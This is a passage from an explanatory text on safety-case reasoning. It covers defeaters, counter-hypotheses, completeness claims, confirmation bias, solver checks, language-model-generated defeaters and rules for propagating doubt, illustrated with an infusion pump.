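They write an ordinary piece of reasoning as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim and the letters after "unless" are defeaters. The dots belong to the formula, because nobody ever knows all the exceptions. Their main example, which they adapted from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, is "Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British citizen". They distinguish three types of defeater by the part of the argument each one attacks:

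| Type | What it attacks | Harry | The pump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebutting | The conclusion | He has renounced his citizenship | A patient received 130% of the prescribed rate |
| Undermining | The evidence or another premise | He was born in London | The laboratory tested an older motor |
| Undercutting | The inference | His parents were foreigners who had not legally settled in Bermuda | Gravity can move fluid while P1 and P2 hold |

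An undercutting defeater leaves the conclusion open. For example, if Harry's parents were foreigners, his birthplace no longer shows that he is British, but he may have moved to the United Kingdom and become a citizen later.

A strategy's counter-hypothesis is closest to an undercutting defeater. It describes a condition under which the goal is, in the words of Goodenough and colleagues, "not necessarily true even if the premises are true". It also partly resembles a rebutting defeater, because the goal is false in the circumstance that sustains the counter-hypothesis. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein illustrate the boundary between the two types with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. If Tweety is a penguin, they call this a rebutting defeater because the conclusion is false. If Tweety is a young bird of a flying species, they call it undercutting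 because the conclusion is uncertain.

But penguins also show that being a bird is not enough to be able to fly, whether or not Tweety is a penguin. Similarly, "this patient's pump is in free flow" rebuts G for one infusion, while "a pump can be in free flow with P1 and P2 true" undercuts the strategy for every infusion. A critic of the strategy needs to establish only the second claim, and can do so without knowing whether any particular patient has received too much.

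### Why the list uses "or" and needs a completeness claim

The subgoals of a strategy form an and-list, so P1 and P2 must both hold before the strategy offers G. The ways a counter-hypothesis could be true form an or-list, so a refutation has to eliminate every one. Ruling out gravity and every other flow through the pump refutes only the first row of the pump's table, and a kink or a second pump could still make the counter-hypothesis true. One row is enough to sustain the counter-hypothesis, provided that the row makes it true. "A nurse hangs the bag higher" would not qualify without a reason to think the patient then receives too much.

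An entry in an or-list may require several conditions at once, which form an and-list. Gravity flow requires a bag above the patient, an open path through the pump and an open path from the pump to the patient. A reviewer can therefore eliminate gravity flow by showing that one of these conditions never occurs while the others do. The Wisconsin incident, for example, required both a misplaced fitting and an open clamp.

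Negating a list joined by "and" gives a list joined by "or". Denying that a lamp's bulb, switch and wiring are all sound means asserting that the bulb, the switch or the wiring is faulty. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against using an or-list in a positive argument merely because the system contains alternatives. With their redundant subsystems A and B, for example, the developer can't argue "A works or B works" and then examine only A, because nobody knows in advance which one will be working. The argument has to cover A alone, B alone and both together, since two working subsystems might interfere with each other.

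The completeness claim, that the list leaves nothing out, needs its own support. Goodenough and colleagues show this with the keypad of a medical device. They list three design errors that could lead to wrong entries: a user presses two keys at once, different users read the markings differently, or one press registers twice. The inference is that if the designers have dealt with every *identified* error, they have dealt with the errors that the keypad design causes. Work on the three known errors cannot eliminate this inference's undercutting defeater, which is that the designers have not identified all the relevant design errors.

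Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) concede in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* that listing doubts only shifts the question to "Have all doubts been identified?" They suggest answering with a further argument, for example that experienced people searched for failures systematically, and telling stakeholders about any remaining doubt. Such an argument is weaker than the one for the pump's three sources, which rests on the fact that fluid has to come from somewhere. A reviewer should look for a division based on a fact like that before relying on the list-makers' experience.

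Sometimes no division is available. In one example, Bloomfield and Rushby are not sure they have listed every source of doubt, so they add "other doubts" as a placeholder.

### The electric light and other faults of wording

An objection that a list of subgoals is incomplete can turn out to be an objection to the goal itself. In Bloomfield and colleagues' example of a newly installed light, the goal is that the light is OK. The subgoals are that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, with a side claim that nothing else needs considering. A critic attacks the side claim by arguing that any of the three might work now but soon fail.

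The critic's objection is a list joined by "or", so one true entry is enough to sustain it. The developer answers the entry about the bulb by showing that it is a long-life LED, but has no evidence either way about the switch or the wiring. The objection is therefore neither sustained nor refuted, and both the side claim and the goal become unsupported.

The developer had read "OK" as "OK now", while the critic expected the light to keep working, so adding more components to the list would not help. The present condition of the bulb, the switch and the wiring may well be enough to show that the light works now, but not that it will keep working. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest restating the goal to say that the light works now and should continue to work for a specified time under a specified pattern of use. The argument can then have one branch for the present and another for the future.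 If the developer had stated at the start what period the goal covered, nobody would have mistaken the ambiguity for a missing component.

The opposite fault is a negation that is too strong. For example, a reviewer might take the counter-hypothesis to be that P1 and P2 hold and the patient receives a *fatal* overdose, and refute it by showing that the bag never holds enough of the drug to kill anyone. The patient could still receive the drug at 150% of the prescribed rate, so G could still be false. Replacing "at least once" with "always" causes the same problem. If the goal and its supposed negation could both be false, refuting the negation does not establish the goal.

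A counter-hypothesis that is easy to refute can also make a review look more thorough than it was. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes that reviewers record why they included each defeater, what they assumed and, above all, why they dismissed it. If a reviewer dismisses the second pump because the ward never uses shared lines and records that reason, the next reviewer will know to reopen the question when the ward starts using them.

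A counter-hypothesis can also contradict a subgoal without anyone noticing. "A software fault makes the controller command a double dose" describes a real danger, but like the earlier rounding error it makes P1 false, so it does not count against the strategy. Refuting it gives evidence for P1 but does not test the strategy. The right-hand column of the pump's table guards against this, because an entry belongs in the list only if someone can explain how all the subgoals could still hold.

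### Attack one strategy or build a counter-case?

A reviewer can also attack the top claim by building a counter-case. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving this job to a different team, which may see things differently and raise doubts the developers would not have thought of. Like someone attacking a computer network, the team needs to find only one weakness, while the developers must defend everything. For the pump, the team could base its counter-case on gravity, a faulty controller or a hazard missing from the original argument.

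Bloomfield and Rushby note that a wholly independent counter-case may have such a different structure that its doubts are irrelevant to the original. They propose starting from the original case and treating each of its claims as a source of possible defeaters. The team still has to argue for each defeater, because just negating the subgoals and concluding that the goal is false would be denying the antecedent. Developing counter-cases is also a lot of work. The six people who reviewed the DeepMind case spent about four person-months on the whole review, which included developing three counter-cases and searching for counterexamples to a single step.

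Attacking one strategy takes less work than building a counter-case, and the result is easier to use. A sustained counter-hypothesis shows the developer exactly which step needs another subgoal, whereas a counter-case based on a faulty controller may not reveal a flaw in any of the argument's strategies. But anyone attacking a strategy assumes that its subgoals are true and accepts its goal as worded, so the attack cannot reveal that P1 is false or that 110% was a dangerous limit. It makes sense to test each strategy while the developers are still writing the argument, when adding a subgoal is easy, and to save the counter-case for a finished argument on which a serious decision depends.

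## How to search for a case where the subgoals hold and the goal fails

People who search for a counterexample to a strategy often want the system to pass, which makes them prone to confirmation bias. To counter this, a team can have people argue against the case, check the counter-hypothesis with an automated solver, or ask a language model for objections.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

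Nancy Leveson of MIT is the best-known critic of safety cases (see her 2011 working paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*). According to Hawkins's summary of her criticism, a safety case starts from the presumption that the system is safe enough, so the people writing it look for support and tend to ignore contrary evidence. They are more tempted to do this if they write the case after finishing the design, when a flaw is expensive to fix.

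There is little evidence that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Haddon-Cave's verdict on the Nimrod safety case is one example, but it concerns a single aircraft. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, describes an experiment on whether the notation engineers use influences the structure of the argument they write. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (2019), Hobbs cites that work as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias, because an analyst using it sets out to argue that the system is safe. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, reject some criticisms as resting on false premises, such as that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. They also found very little research on whether safety cases improve safety.

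Defenders of safety cases replied in a 2014 mailing-list debate, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*. Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld defined the bias narrowly, as believing something, acting on it, experiencing the world as if it were true, and ending up believing it more strongly. He argued that critics would have to show this happening in individual safety-case assessors. He saw no reason why safety cases in particular should produce the bias, since civil aviation assessors read much the same arguments and evidence, even when the documents aren't called safety cases. Some companies present the same material under both systems. Ladkin had also taught logical reasoning for decades without noticing the bias affect how trained students judged arguments.

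Tracy White (2014), who had written several safety cases, replied with an example. An inquiry into the Waterfall rail accident in Australia had recommended an emergency door release for passenger trains. White set out to argue that the device made a train safer, but the evidence showed that the train would be safer overall with the device removed or disabled. White conceded that a safety-case author can ignore unwelcome evidence, but said that an engineer working under prescriptive rules can too, and called it dishonest in both cases.

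These replies do not fully answer the charge. Ladkin's argument is mainly about people who assess a finished case, whereas Leveson is concerned with what its authors look for. An assessor can reason perfectly about a document that never mentions gravity and still miss free flow. White's example shows that an author can give up a conclusion when the evidence contradicts it, but somebody had collected that evidence. When a strategy lacks a subgoal, there may be no such evidence because nobody thought to look for it. Bias, unlike dishonesty, can also affect someone who is trying to be fair.

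One remedy is to ask people for counterexamples. Hobbs describes how engineers at BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems, stopped asking programmers whether they followed a process and instead asked whether they could think of an occasion when somebody had not. Some programmers then mentioned long-standing worries. Hobbs thinks this puts confirmation bias to good use, because it sets people looking for evidence that the system is unsafe. For the infusion pump, the question "Do P1 and P2 keep the flow within the limit?" becomes "How could the patient receive too much while P1 and P2 hold?"

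### Challenge by people

Hawkins builds such questions into the writing of the case. After each split, the developers stop and look for significant challenges to every part of it, including the context and the strategy. They decide how to answer each challenge, make the necessary changes and only then split the subgoals further. For his insulin pump, they raise these challenges, besides the allergic reactions already mentioned:

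- The design document may not match the pump that the factory makes.
- Users may modify the pump.
- Users may not follow the user's guide.
- The hazard log may be incomplete.

The developers can rebut a challenge, change the system or the argument, give separate reasons for confidence, add a claim about how people will operate the system, or monitor the system in use. In the example, they rebut the worry about modifications with tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof. They answer the worry about the hazard log by arguing that they compiled it carefully and by giving users a procedure for reporting new hazards.

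Of the four challenges listed, only the incomplete hazard log directly tests the strategy. The other three also matter, but they concern whether the pump and its use match the context in the safety case.

A hazard-led search starts from known ways people have been harmed. The reviewer takes incident reports and published hazard lists and asks whether the subgoals, if true, would have prevented each event. This would quickly expose the gap in the pump's original argument, because the FDA's list includes free flow and P1 and P2 do not prevent it. Hawkins especially values independent reviewers because they bring in such knowledge from elsewhere. The search typically misses hazards that nobody has recorded yet. For example, the misplaced fitting in the Wisconsin hospital might not have been on any list before the incident.

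An adversarial search starts from the argument itself. Armstrong and Paynter proposed attacking safety arguments with counter-arguments, and a 2007 journal version of their work presents a general framework for "deconstructing" safety arguments, with GSN as one example. They borrowed techniques from literary theory, where deconstruction is a way of reading, associated with the philosopher Jacques Derrida, in which the reader looks for what a text assumes or pushes aside. An adversary reading the pump's case this way might notice that it covers only parts that *make* fluid move and assumes that fluid otherwise stays still. The adversary would then write out the free-flow scenario as a counter-argument.

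Writing the counter-argument out in full is useful because the adversary has to explain how the harm would happen. Saying only that "there may be other causes" does not yet give a counterexample. But an adversary may also become attached to a conclusion, and accept a scenario because it makes the pump look dangerous, without noticing that it violates P1. Somebody else should therefore check that the subgoals hold in the scenario.

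Developers know the system but tend to miss flaws in the assumptions behind its design because they share them. Outsiders may question those assumptions, but they usually know much less about the system, as Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs as Judges*. A safety case for air traffic control can run to more than 500 pages and refer to about 400 other documents. Reviewers may have to find the argument in these before they can criticise it, and some end up checking mainly the presentation. Yu and colleagues describe a four-stage procedure by Tim Kelly in which reviewers work out what the argument is, check its notation, check whether it is expressed fully enough, and only then try to defeat it. Because that stage comes last, a reviewer who runs out of time may never search for a counterexample.

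The effort may still be justified. A contributor to another thread on the same mailing list, *Safety Cases*, recalled many quantitative risk analyses of finished or nearly finished designs. According to the contributor, the only ones that led anyone to find and correct an unsafe design did so when someone reviewed the analysis, not when the analysts carried it out. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the idea that people are better at finding gaps in other people's work than in their own. To limit the work, Hawkins advises developers to concentrate on challenges that could threaten the case and not to list trivial ones.

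### A formal check with a solver

Rushby argues that the reasoning in an assurance case should approach the standard of mathematical proof, even though the supporting evidence may be uncertain. If engineers can write the goal and subgoals as formulas, a solver can search for a counterexample among all the possibilities those formulas allow.

Chen, Deng and Du (2023), in *Trusta*, describe a desktop program that does this for every split in an assurance case. It takes formulas F1 to Fn for the subgoals and F for the goal, and asks whether the following can be true:

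> F1 and F2 and … and Fn and not F

The counter-hypothesis is that the subgoals hold and the goal fails. If the solver finds values that make this true, it returns them as a counterexample. The split is sound as written if no such values exist. In one example, the goal is a response time below 2, where the response time is the sum of processing time and sending time. When Chen and colleagues loosened the limit on sending time to 1.5, the solver returned a processing time of 0.9 and a sending time of 1.4, for a response time of 2.3.

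For the pump, an engineer can use four statements about any one minute of an infusion:

- **W** (wrong command): the controller commands more than 110% of the prescribed rate.
- **O** (motor overrun): the motor pushes fluid faster than commanded.
- **U** (undriven flow): the patient receives fluid faster than the motor is pushing it.
- **T** (too fast): the patient receives fluid at more than 110% of the prescribed rate.

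P1 says that W is false in every minute, P2 says the same of O, and P3 says it of U. If G fails, T is true in at least one minute, so the solver only has to consider that minute. The engineer also needs a rule that connects the statements:

> Too fast a flow requires a wrong command, a motor overrun or undriven flow: if T, then W or O or U.

Suppose the engineer enters P1, P2, "not G" and the rule. Since T is true, the rule requires W, O or U to be true. P1 rules out W and P2 rules out O, so the solver makes U true and reports a counterexample. If the engineer adds P3, which rules out U, nothing can satisfy the rule, and the solver reports no counterexample.

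| What the engineer enters | What the solver reports |
| --- | --- |
| The rule, P1, P2, not G | A counterexample, with U true |
| The rule, P1, P2, P3, not G | No counterexample |
| A shorter rule ("if T, then W or O"), P1, P2, not G | No counterexample |
| No rule, P1, P2, P3, not G | A counterexample, with W, O and U all false |

The shorter rule is dangerous because an engineer who has never thought of gravity will leave out undriven flow, just as the developers left P3 out of the safety case. The solver will then find no counterexample to the original, inadequate strategy. The rule is itself a completeness claim, namely that W, O and U are the only ways the flow can be too fast, and the solver does not check it.

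For this pump, the engineer can prove the rule from the inequalities used earlier. If W, O and U are all false, the inequalities for P1, P2 and P3 all hold, so the flow is within the limit and T is false too. The proof works because U covers all flow beyond what the motor is pushing, whatever its cause.

But if the engineer defines U as "fluid flows while the motor is stopped", the rule becomes false, although the formulas and the solver's answers stay the same. For example, if the prescribed rate is 100 millilitres an hour, gravity could add 20 to the motor's 100 while W, O and U are all false. The solver cannot detect the mistake because it works only with the letters, not their definitions.

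A person also has to interpret a solver's counterexample. "U is true" could mean gravity, a squeezed bag or a second pump on the same line, so the person has to describe a circumstance that could occur within the stated context. If no such circumstance could occur, the formulas probably lack a fact about the pump, which the engineer should add as a premise and support with evidence.

The main case study in *Trusta* is a driverless warehouse vehicle that must stop before it hits an obstacle, without braking so hard that its load slides off. It detects obstacles 3 metres away, travels at up to 1 m/s, reacts within 0.1 seconds and decelerates at between 0.18 and 0.5 m/s². At the gentlest braking, it travels up to 0.1 metres while reacting and about 2.78 metres while braking, so it stops in time. Without a minimum deceleration, it could meet all the other conditions and still hit the obstacle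 because it slowed too gently. Chen and colleagues say that building the case showed the need for this minimum.

The formulas model the obstacle as stationary, but obstacles in the warehouse include people and other vehicles. Two such vehicles meeting head-on could need 5.76 metres between them, but they would detect each other at 3 metres. If the warehouse's routes allow such a meeting, it is a counterexample that the solver could not have found.

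For a small problem, running the solver takes very little effort, and most of the work is writing the formulas. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, translate the vehicle's 20 claims. It failed on the five broadest, which stated no explicit constraint, so people had to write those formulas by hand. One of the five was the top goal, that the vehicle "can stop safely". Most of the other translations had sound logic, although people often had to correct the variable names. A newer model would probably do better, but somebody would still have to decide what "safely" means.

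### Defeaters written by language models

A language model can read a safety case written in ordinary language and suggest objections in seconds. Yu and colleagues tested four models as reviewers: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, put them into the prompts, and gave the models assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. They measured how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. All four found and described some problems, but the models sometimes invented things or wrote comments too general to help a developer. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still needed.

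Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, reports on 171 defeaters that GPT-4, an older model, wrote for parts of two real assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. Three reviewers assessed whether each defeater made clear what the flaw was, where in the case it lay and why it mattered. About 52% were concrete on all three points. Only about 5% were beyond repair, for instance because they were irrelevant or incoherent.

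Eight practitioners also used the method while working on assurance cases. They added about 32% of the model's defeaters to their cases and found the method especially useful as a check after their own first attempt. About 23% of the defeaters in this study came only from the humans and about 30% only from the model, which is a good reason to use both.

Viger argues that this is a fairly safe use of a language model, because an invented defeater creates false doubt rather than false confidence. That is true of each defeater alone, but a long list of weak defeaters can still inflate confidence. It also takes reviewers' time, because they have to read and judge every item.

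Judging them is harder than it sounds. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, examined how two expert reviewers had rated the GPT-4 defeaters. For each part of a defeater, the reviewers gave 0 if it was missing or unacceptable, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

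| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | Large Hadron Collider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the flaw is | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where it lies | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why it matters | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The two reviewers' scores for why a flaw in the cruise-control case mattered agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters, which is no better than chance. Agreement by chance was likely because both gave mostly high scores.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort items into categories, to rate the "what" and "why" parts automatically. They trained the classifiers mainly on defeaters the reviewers had agreed about and tested them on defeaters the reviewers had disputed. They report an average F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, of 0.84. This score compares the classifier with both reviewers together, so when one reviewer says "generic" and the other says "specific",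 either answer matches one of them. Compared with one reviewer at a time, the classifier they considered best overall scored between 0.43 and 0.69.

That classifier was also lenient. It gave the top score to 169 of 184 disputed parts, while the two reviewers gave that score to 102 and 125. A safety team should not yet use it to decide which objections to ignore.

Earlier experiments are mainly of historical interest. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the claims from two assurance cases one at a time, without examples or information about the systems. They compared its objections with defeaters that people had written, 103 for the Large Hadron Collider and 20 for the battery of a small drone. For each system, the model fully identified more than half of the defeaters and partly identified more than a third. It missed the remaining 17 across the two cases.

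The model had trouble finding defeaters that challenged an unstated assumption. One claim in the collider case said that the protection system would trigger only if it lost a 10-megahertz signal. The human analysts asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one might give a false reading, but the model did not raise this doubt. In the drone case, however, it suggested five plausible defeaters that the analysts had overlooked. One was that the drone might use up its battery dodging interference such as birds, which do attack drones.

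In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 Turbo 22 questions about the notation of eliminative argumentation. Two researchers rated the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. This shows that the model could answer questions about the notation accurately and write sample defeaters, but not that it could find a flaw in a real case.

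Models have improved a great deal since these experiments, so the error rates reported are a poor guide to those of current models. The measures used also don't show whether a defeater challenges the strategy, since it can be specific, coherent and useful without doing so. Rohlinger and colleagues cite the safety researcher Mallory Graydon's 2025 concern that work on generated defeaters tends to treat hazards and failures as defeaters, although these differ from flaws in the logic. A model given only P2 would probably list reasons why a motor might run too fast, all of which would make P2 false. To test the strategy, the reviewer should give the model G, P1, P2 and the context together, ask for circumstances in which G fails, and require it to explain why P1 and P2 still hold in each one.

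### Combining the searches and recording an empty one

| Search | What it is good at finding | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard-led review | Gaps that past accidents have already revealed | New hazards | Collecting and reading incident records |
| Adversarial review | Assumptions that the argument takes for granted | Whatever the adversary knows too little to imagine | Skilled people's time |
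| Solver | Any counterexample that the formulas allow | Anything the formulas leave out | Writing and checking the formulas |
| Language model | Many varied suggestions, including some that people overlook | Has missed challenges to unstated assumptions | Judging the suggestions |

Only the solver can check every possibility, but it is limited to what its formulas describe. People and language models can suggest what the formulas lack, so it makes sense to use them first. If one of them suggests that a second pump feeds the same line, for example, the engineer can check whether the solver's rule covers it. The solver can then check every combination of the listed causes, which people do badly when there are many.

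A team should not automate the whole search, even if it could. Habli and colleagues raise the possibility that safety cases work partly by making engineers understand their system better, which might not happen if a program did the work. An engineer who has tried to think of every way the device could overdose a patient may well design a better valve.

Sometimes none of these searches finds anything. Hawkins considers this an acceptable result and says that checking builds confidence in the case, though how much depends on how good the search was. He recommends keeping challenges and their answers on record after the team has dealt with them, so that later readers can see what the developers considered. The team can keep them in a separate view to avoid cluttering the main argument.

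The entry should say "we found no counterexample", not "there is no counterexample", unless the team has a proof. It should also give enough detail for another team to repeat the search or find its weak points. For the pump's repaired strategy, it might read:

- **Tested:** whether P1, P2 and P3 are enough for G, with the exact wording and the context of routine hospital use.
- **People:** two developers and an outside nurse, who spent three hours on it and used the FDA's hazard list and ECRI's free-flow reports.
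- **Solver:** the formulas, the rule, the definition of U, and the name of the engineer who checked that the rule covers every source of flow.
- **Language model:** its name and version, the full prompt, all 40 suggestions, and the reason for rejecting each one.
- **Result:** no counterexample found.
- **Search again if:** the valve, the tubing or the way nurses connect the pump changes.

In this search, the team would reject gravity, a squeezed bag, a released kink and a second pump as counterexamples because P3 rules them out, but each could still harm a patient if P3 is false. The team should therefore give the list to whoever has to produce the evidence for P3, because a valve test that covers only gravity would leave the other three unexamined.

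## When the strategy counts as confirmed, inadequate or undecided

After the search, the reviewer gives one of three verdicts on the strategy:

- **Inadequate:** at least one credible circumstance within the context satisfies every subgoal and violates the goal.
- **Confirmed:** the reviewer has refuted the counter-hypothesis to a stated standard.
- **Undecided:** the reviewer has done neither.

A circumstance is credible if somebody can explain how it would arise, given the system and use described in the safety case. Free flow through the infusion pump is credible because the bag hangs above the patient and nothing described in the case blocks the tubing. An unknown force that might push the fluid is not credible, because nobody could check whether P1 and P2 would still hold. If the strategy is meant to show only that the subgoals make the goal likely, the circumstance must also be common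 enough that the goal would not be likely even when the subgoals hold.

The team should set the standard before it starts, including which kinds of refutation count. Otherwise, people who have found nothing after a week will be tempted to decide that a week was enough. A deductive refutation counts, and so does elimination by list if the reviewer can also support the claim that the list is complete. If the only evidence is a search that found nothing, the strategy remains undecided.

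The pump's original strategy, from P1 and P2 to G, is inadequate. With P3 added, it is confirmed, because the inequalities rule out every counterexample. If the developers had instead added four subgoals ruling out extra flow from gravity, a squeezed bag, a released kink and a second pump, the strategy would be undecided, because nobody has named a fifth cause or shown that there isn't one.

### Why a doubt leaves the goal unsupported

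A verdict on the strategy does not settle whether G is true. In Assurance 2.0, every claim is true, false or unsupported, and Bloomfield and colleagues give rules for working out which. A goal is true if all its subgoals and any side claim are true. Otherwise it is unsupported. The rules for an ordinary defeater, meaning one that is not an exact defeater, depend on what reviewers have found out about it:

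| The defeater | The claim it affects |
| --- | --- |
| Refuted | Keeps the status it would have without the defeater |
| Sustained | Unsupported |
| Not investigated, or investigated without a result | Unsupported |

A defeater that targets a reasoning step affects the claim above that step, so the pump's counter-hypothesis affects G. An unrefuted defeater overrides all the evidence for G and leaves G unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case. Even a note such as "I think there's something missing here" has this effect until somebody investigates it.

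A sustained defeater shows only that the argument fails to establish G, so G may still be true. Two manufacturers could submit the pump's original case word for word, one for a pump with an excellent valve that the case never mentions and the other for a pump with no valve. The strategy would be inadequate for both pumps, but only the second pump would be dangerous. To show that G is false, a critic would need evidence about the pump itself, such as a report of a patient who received too much.

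The pump's argument goes through five stages:

| Stage | Verdict on the strategy | Status of G |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developers have good evidence for P1 and P2, and nobody has questioned the strategy | Undecided | True |
| A reviewer notes that fluid might reach the patient some other way | Undecided | Unsupported |
| The reviewer describes free flow and shows that P1 and P2 still hold | Inadequate | Unsupported |
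| The developers add P3 but have no evidence for it yet | Confirmed | Unsupported |
| Tests show that P3 holds | Confirmed | True |

G is unsupported in all three middle stages, but the team has to investigate a doubt in the first, repair the argument in the second and test the pump in the third. A report should therefore give the verdict on the strategy as well as the status of the goal. If the tests had shown that P3 was false, G would have stayed unsupported, but the strategy would still have been confirmed.

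As the top row shows, G counts as true even if nobody has examined the strategy. This is because Clarissa, the software that applies the rules, assumes that every reasoning step is sound until somebody attaches a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues do expect people to judge the written justification for each step. They considered having reviewers tick a box for each step they had checked, but preferred defeaters because a defeater can record what is wrong. The drawback is that an unexamined step looks the same as one that passed. A team can avoid this by attaching the counter-hypothesis to every strategy at the start, as an open doubt, and removing it only when someone has refuted it.

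### Two other ways to handle a doubt

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has had symbols for challenges since the third version of its standard. *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021), a set of slides from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), links this "dialectic extension" to Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases. A dashed arrow marks a challenge, and a cross marks whatever the challenge has defeated. A defender who defeats the challenge with a counter-challenge can remove the cross.

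The notation has no fixed rule for how far a defeat spreads. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group calls this "a matter for expert judgement" and asks authors to write down their reasons. In one of its examples, a challenge defeats the strategy that links two subgoals to a goal. The experts still consider the goal true, so they do not cross it out, but it is now unsupported and the authors have to fix that. The goal would have the same status under Assurance 2.0.

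The two methods give different results for another of the group's examples, in which a goal has three subgoals and new evidence defeats one of them. The subgoals might concern the product, the process that produced it and experience in the field. The experts decide that the remaining two still support the goal, though less strongly. Under Assurance 2.0 the goal would be unsupported, because a goal needs all its subgoals.

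Expert judgement gives the more sensible answer here if each subgoal is a separate reason to believe the goal. But the pump needs P1, P2 and P3 together, and the arrows in the diagram look the same in both situations. It would be better to write in the strategy that any two of the three subgoals are enough. A reviewer could then look for a circumstance in which two subgoals hold and the goal fails.

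*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025), presented at the European Safety and Reliability conference (ESREL), gives another rule. A claim can be true, false or uncertain. Each step in the argument has a justification, which explains why the subclaims support the claim. If the justification is true, the claim takes the combined value of the subclaims. If the justification is false or uncertain, the claim is uncertain.

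| Situation | Assurance 2.0 | GSN | Hafver and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The strategy is inadequate and all subgoals are true | Unsupported | Experts decide | Uncertain |
| Someone has raised a doubt about the strategy and nobody has settled it | Unsupported | Experts decide | Uncertain |
| The strategy is confirmed and one subgoal is false | Unsupported | Experts decide | False |

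The bottom row is a problem for the ESREL rule. For the earlier pump with the faulty controller and the weak motor, P1 is false and the strategy is confirmed, so the rule makes G false, even though the patient never receives too much. Applying the rule commits the fallacy of denying the antecedent unless the justification also shows that the goal *cannot* hold without the subgoals.

It works better for Hafver and colleagues' example, a program that looks for cracks in photographs of a structure. The top claim is that the program finds cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure up close. The subclaim is that it does as well as experts looking at the same photographs, and the justification is that experts do as well from photographs as in person. If the justification is true and the program does worse than the experts on the photographs, it is also worse than an expert on site.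 Hafver and colleagues have strong evidence for the subclaim in this example but leave open whether experts find more cracks in person, so the top claim is uncertain. They have not yet tested the method on real cases.

### How sure must a reviewer be?

In *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2020) proposes a very demanding standard, indefeasibility, for the whole case, including each strategy. A justification is indefeasible if no new information would make us give up the belief it supports. He adds that, more realistically, we must be unable to *imagine* any such information.

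The idea comes from epistemology. Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, but in 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases that seemed to refute this definition. Rushby illustrates the problem with an older example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two o'clock, and it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, yet she is right only by luck. The manufacturer whose pump has an excellent valve is in a similar position if it relies on the original safety case, because G is true but P1 and P2 are not enough to make it true.

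One response, which Rushby traces to several philosophers writing around 1970, requires that the justification have no defeaters. Alice's justification has one, because she would no longer trust the clock if she learned that it had stopped.

Another well-known example shows a problem with this requirement. Tom Grabit steals a library book, and we see him do it. Unknown to us, his mother says that he is away and that his identical twin is in the library, but she has dementia and there is no twin. Her statement is false, yet it would have made us doubt our belief if we had heard it. The definition therefore has to allow for defeaters that are themselves defeated, and philosophers still argue about how. Rushby does not pursue this debate further. Engineers cannot check their beliefs against a perfect record of the truth, so he uses indefeasibility only as a test of whether a belief is well enough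 justified.

The obvious objection is that no reviewer can know that a case has passed this test, because no one can be sure of having thought of all the "unknown unknowns".

Rushby concedes that nobody can be sure in the abstract, but he values the standard because it makes authors argue that they have thought of everything. They can often do this by moving the doubt out of the reasoning and into the evidence. For a list of hazards, they would support the completeness claim with evidence about the method they used, how carefully they applied it and how well it has worked before. An author who settles for an inductive step admits that other conditions may matter but does not have to say why the stated ones should be enough. An author who uses a deductive step tells reviewers "this is where we make our stand", so they know what to attack.

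Rushby thinks such a high standard helps prevent endless objections rather than inviting them, because a thorough case already answers most of them. In his example, a reviewer disputes that all men are mortal because he owns a CD called *The Immortal James Brown*, and the author can reply that James Brown is dead.

Rushby's reply succeeds for the pump's repaired strategy, because P1, P2 and P3 will still imply G whatever anyone discovers about tubing or nurses. A discovery could only show that one of the three is false. The reply is less convincing for a list of hazards. If the reviewers cannot imagine another hazard, there may be none, or they may only lack imagination. The Wisconsin hospital's thorough analysis still missed the misplaced fitting. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves say that a judgement of indefeasibility may rest on hazard analysis, "which can never be declared perfect".

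Indefeasibility is therefore a good goal for a search but not a good property to certify. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) still aim for it, but they approach it through logical soundness, probability, challenge by critics and the risks that remain.

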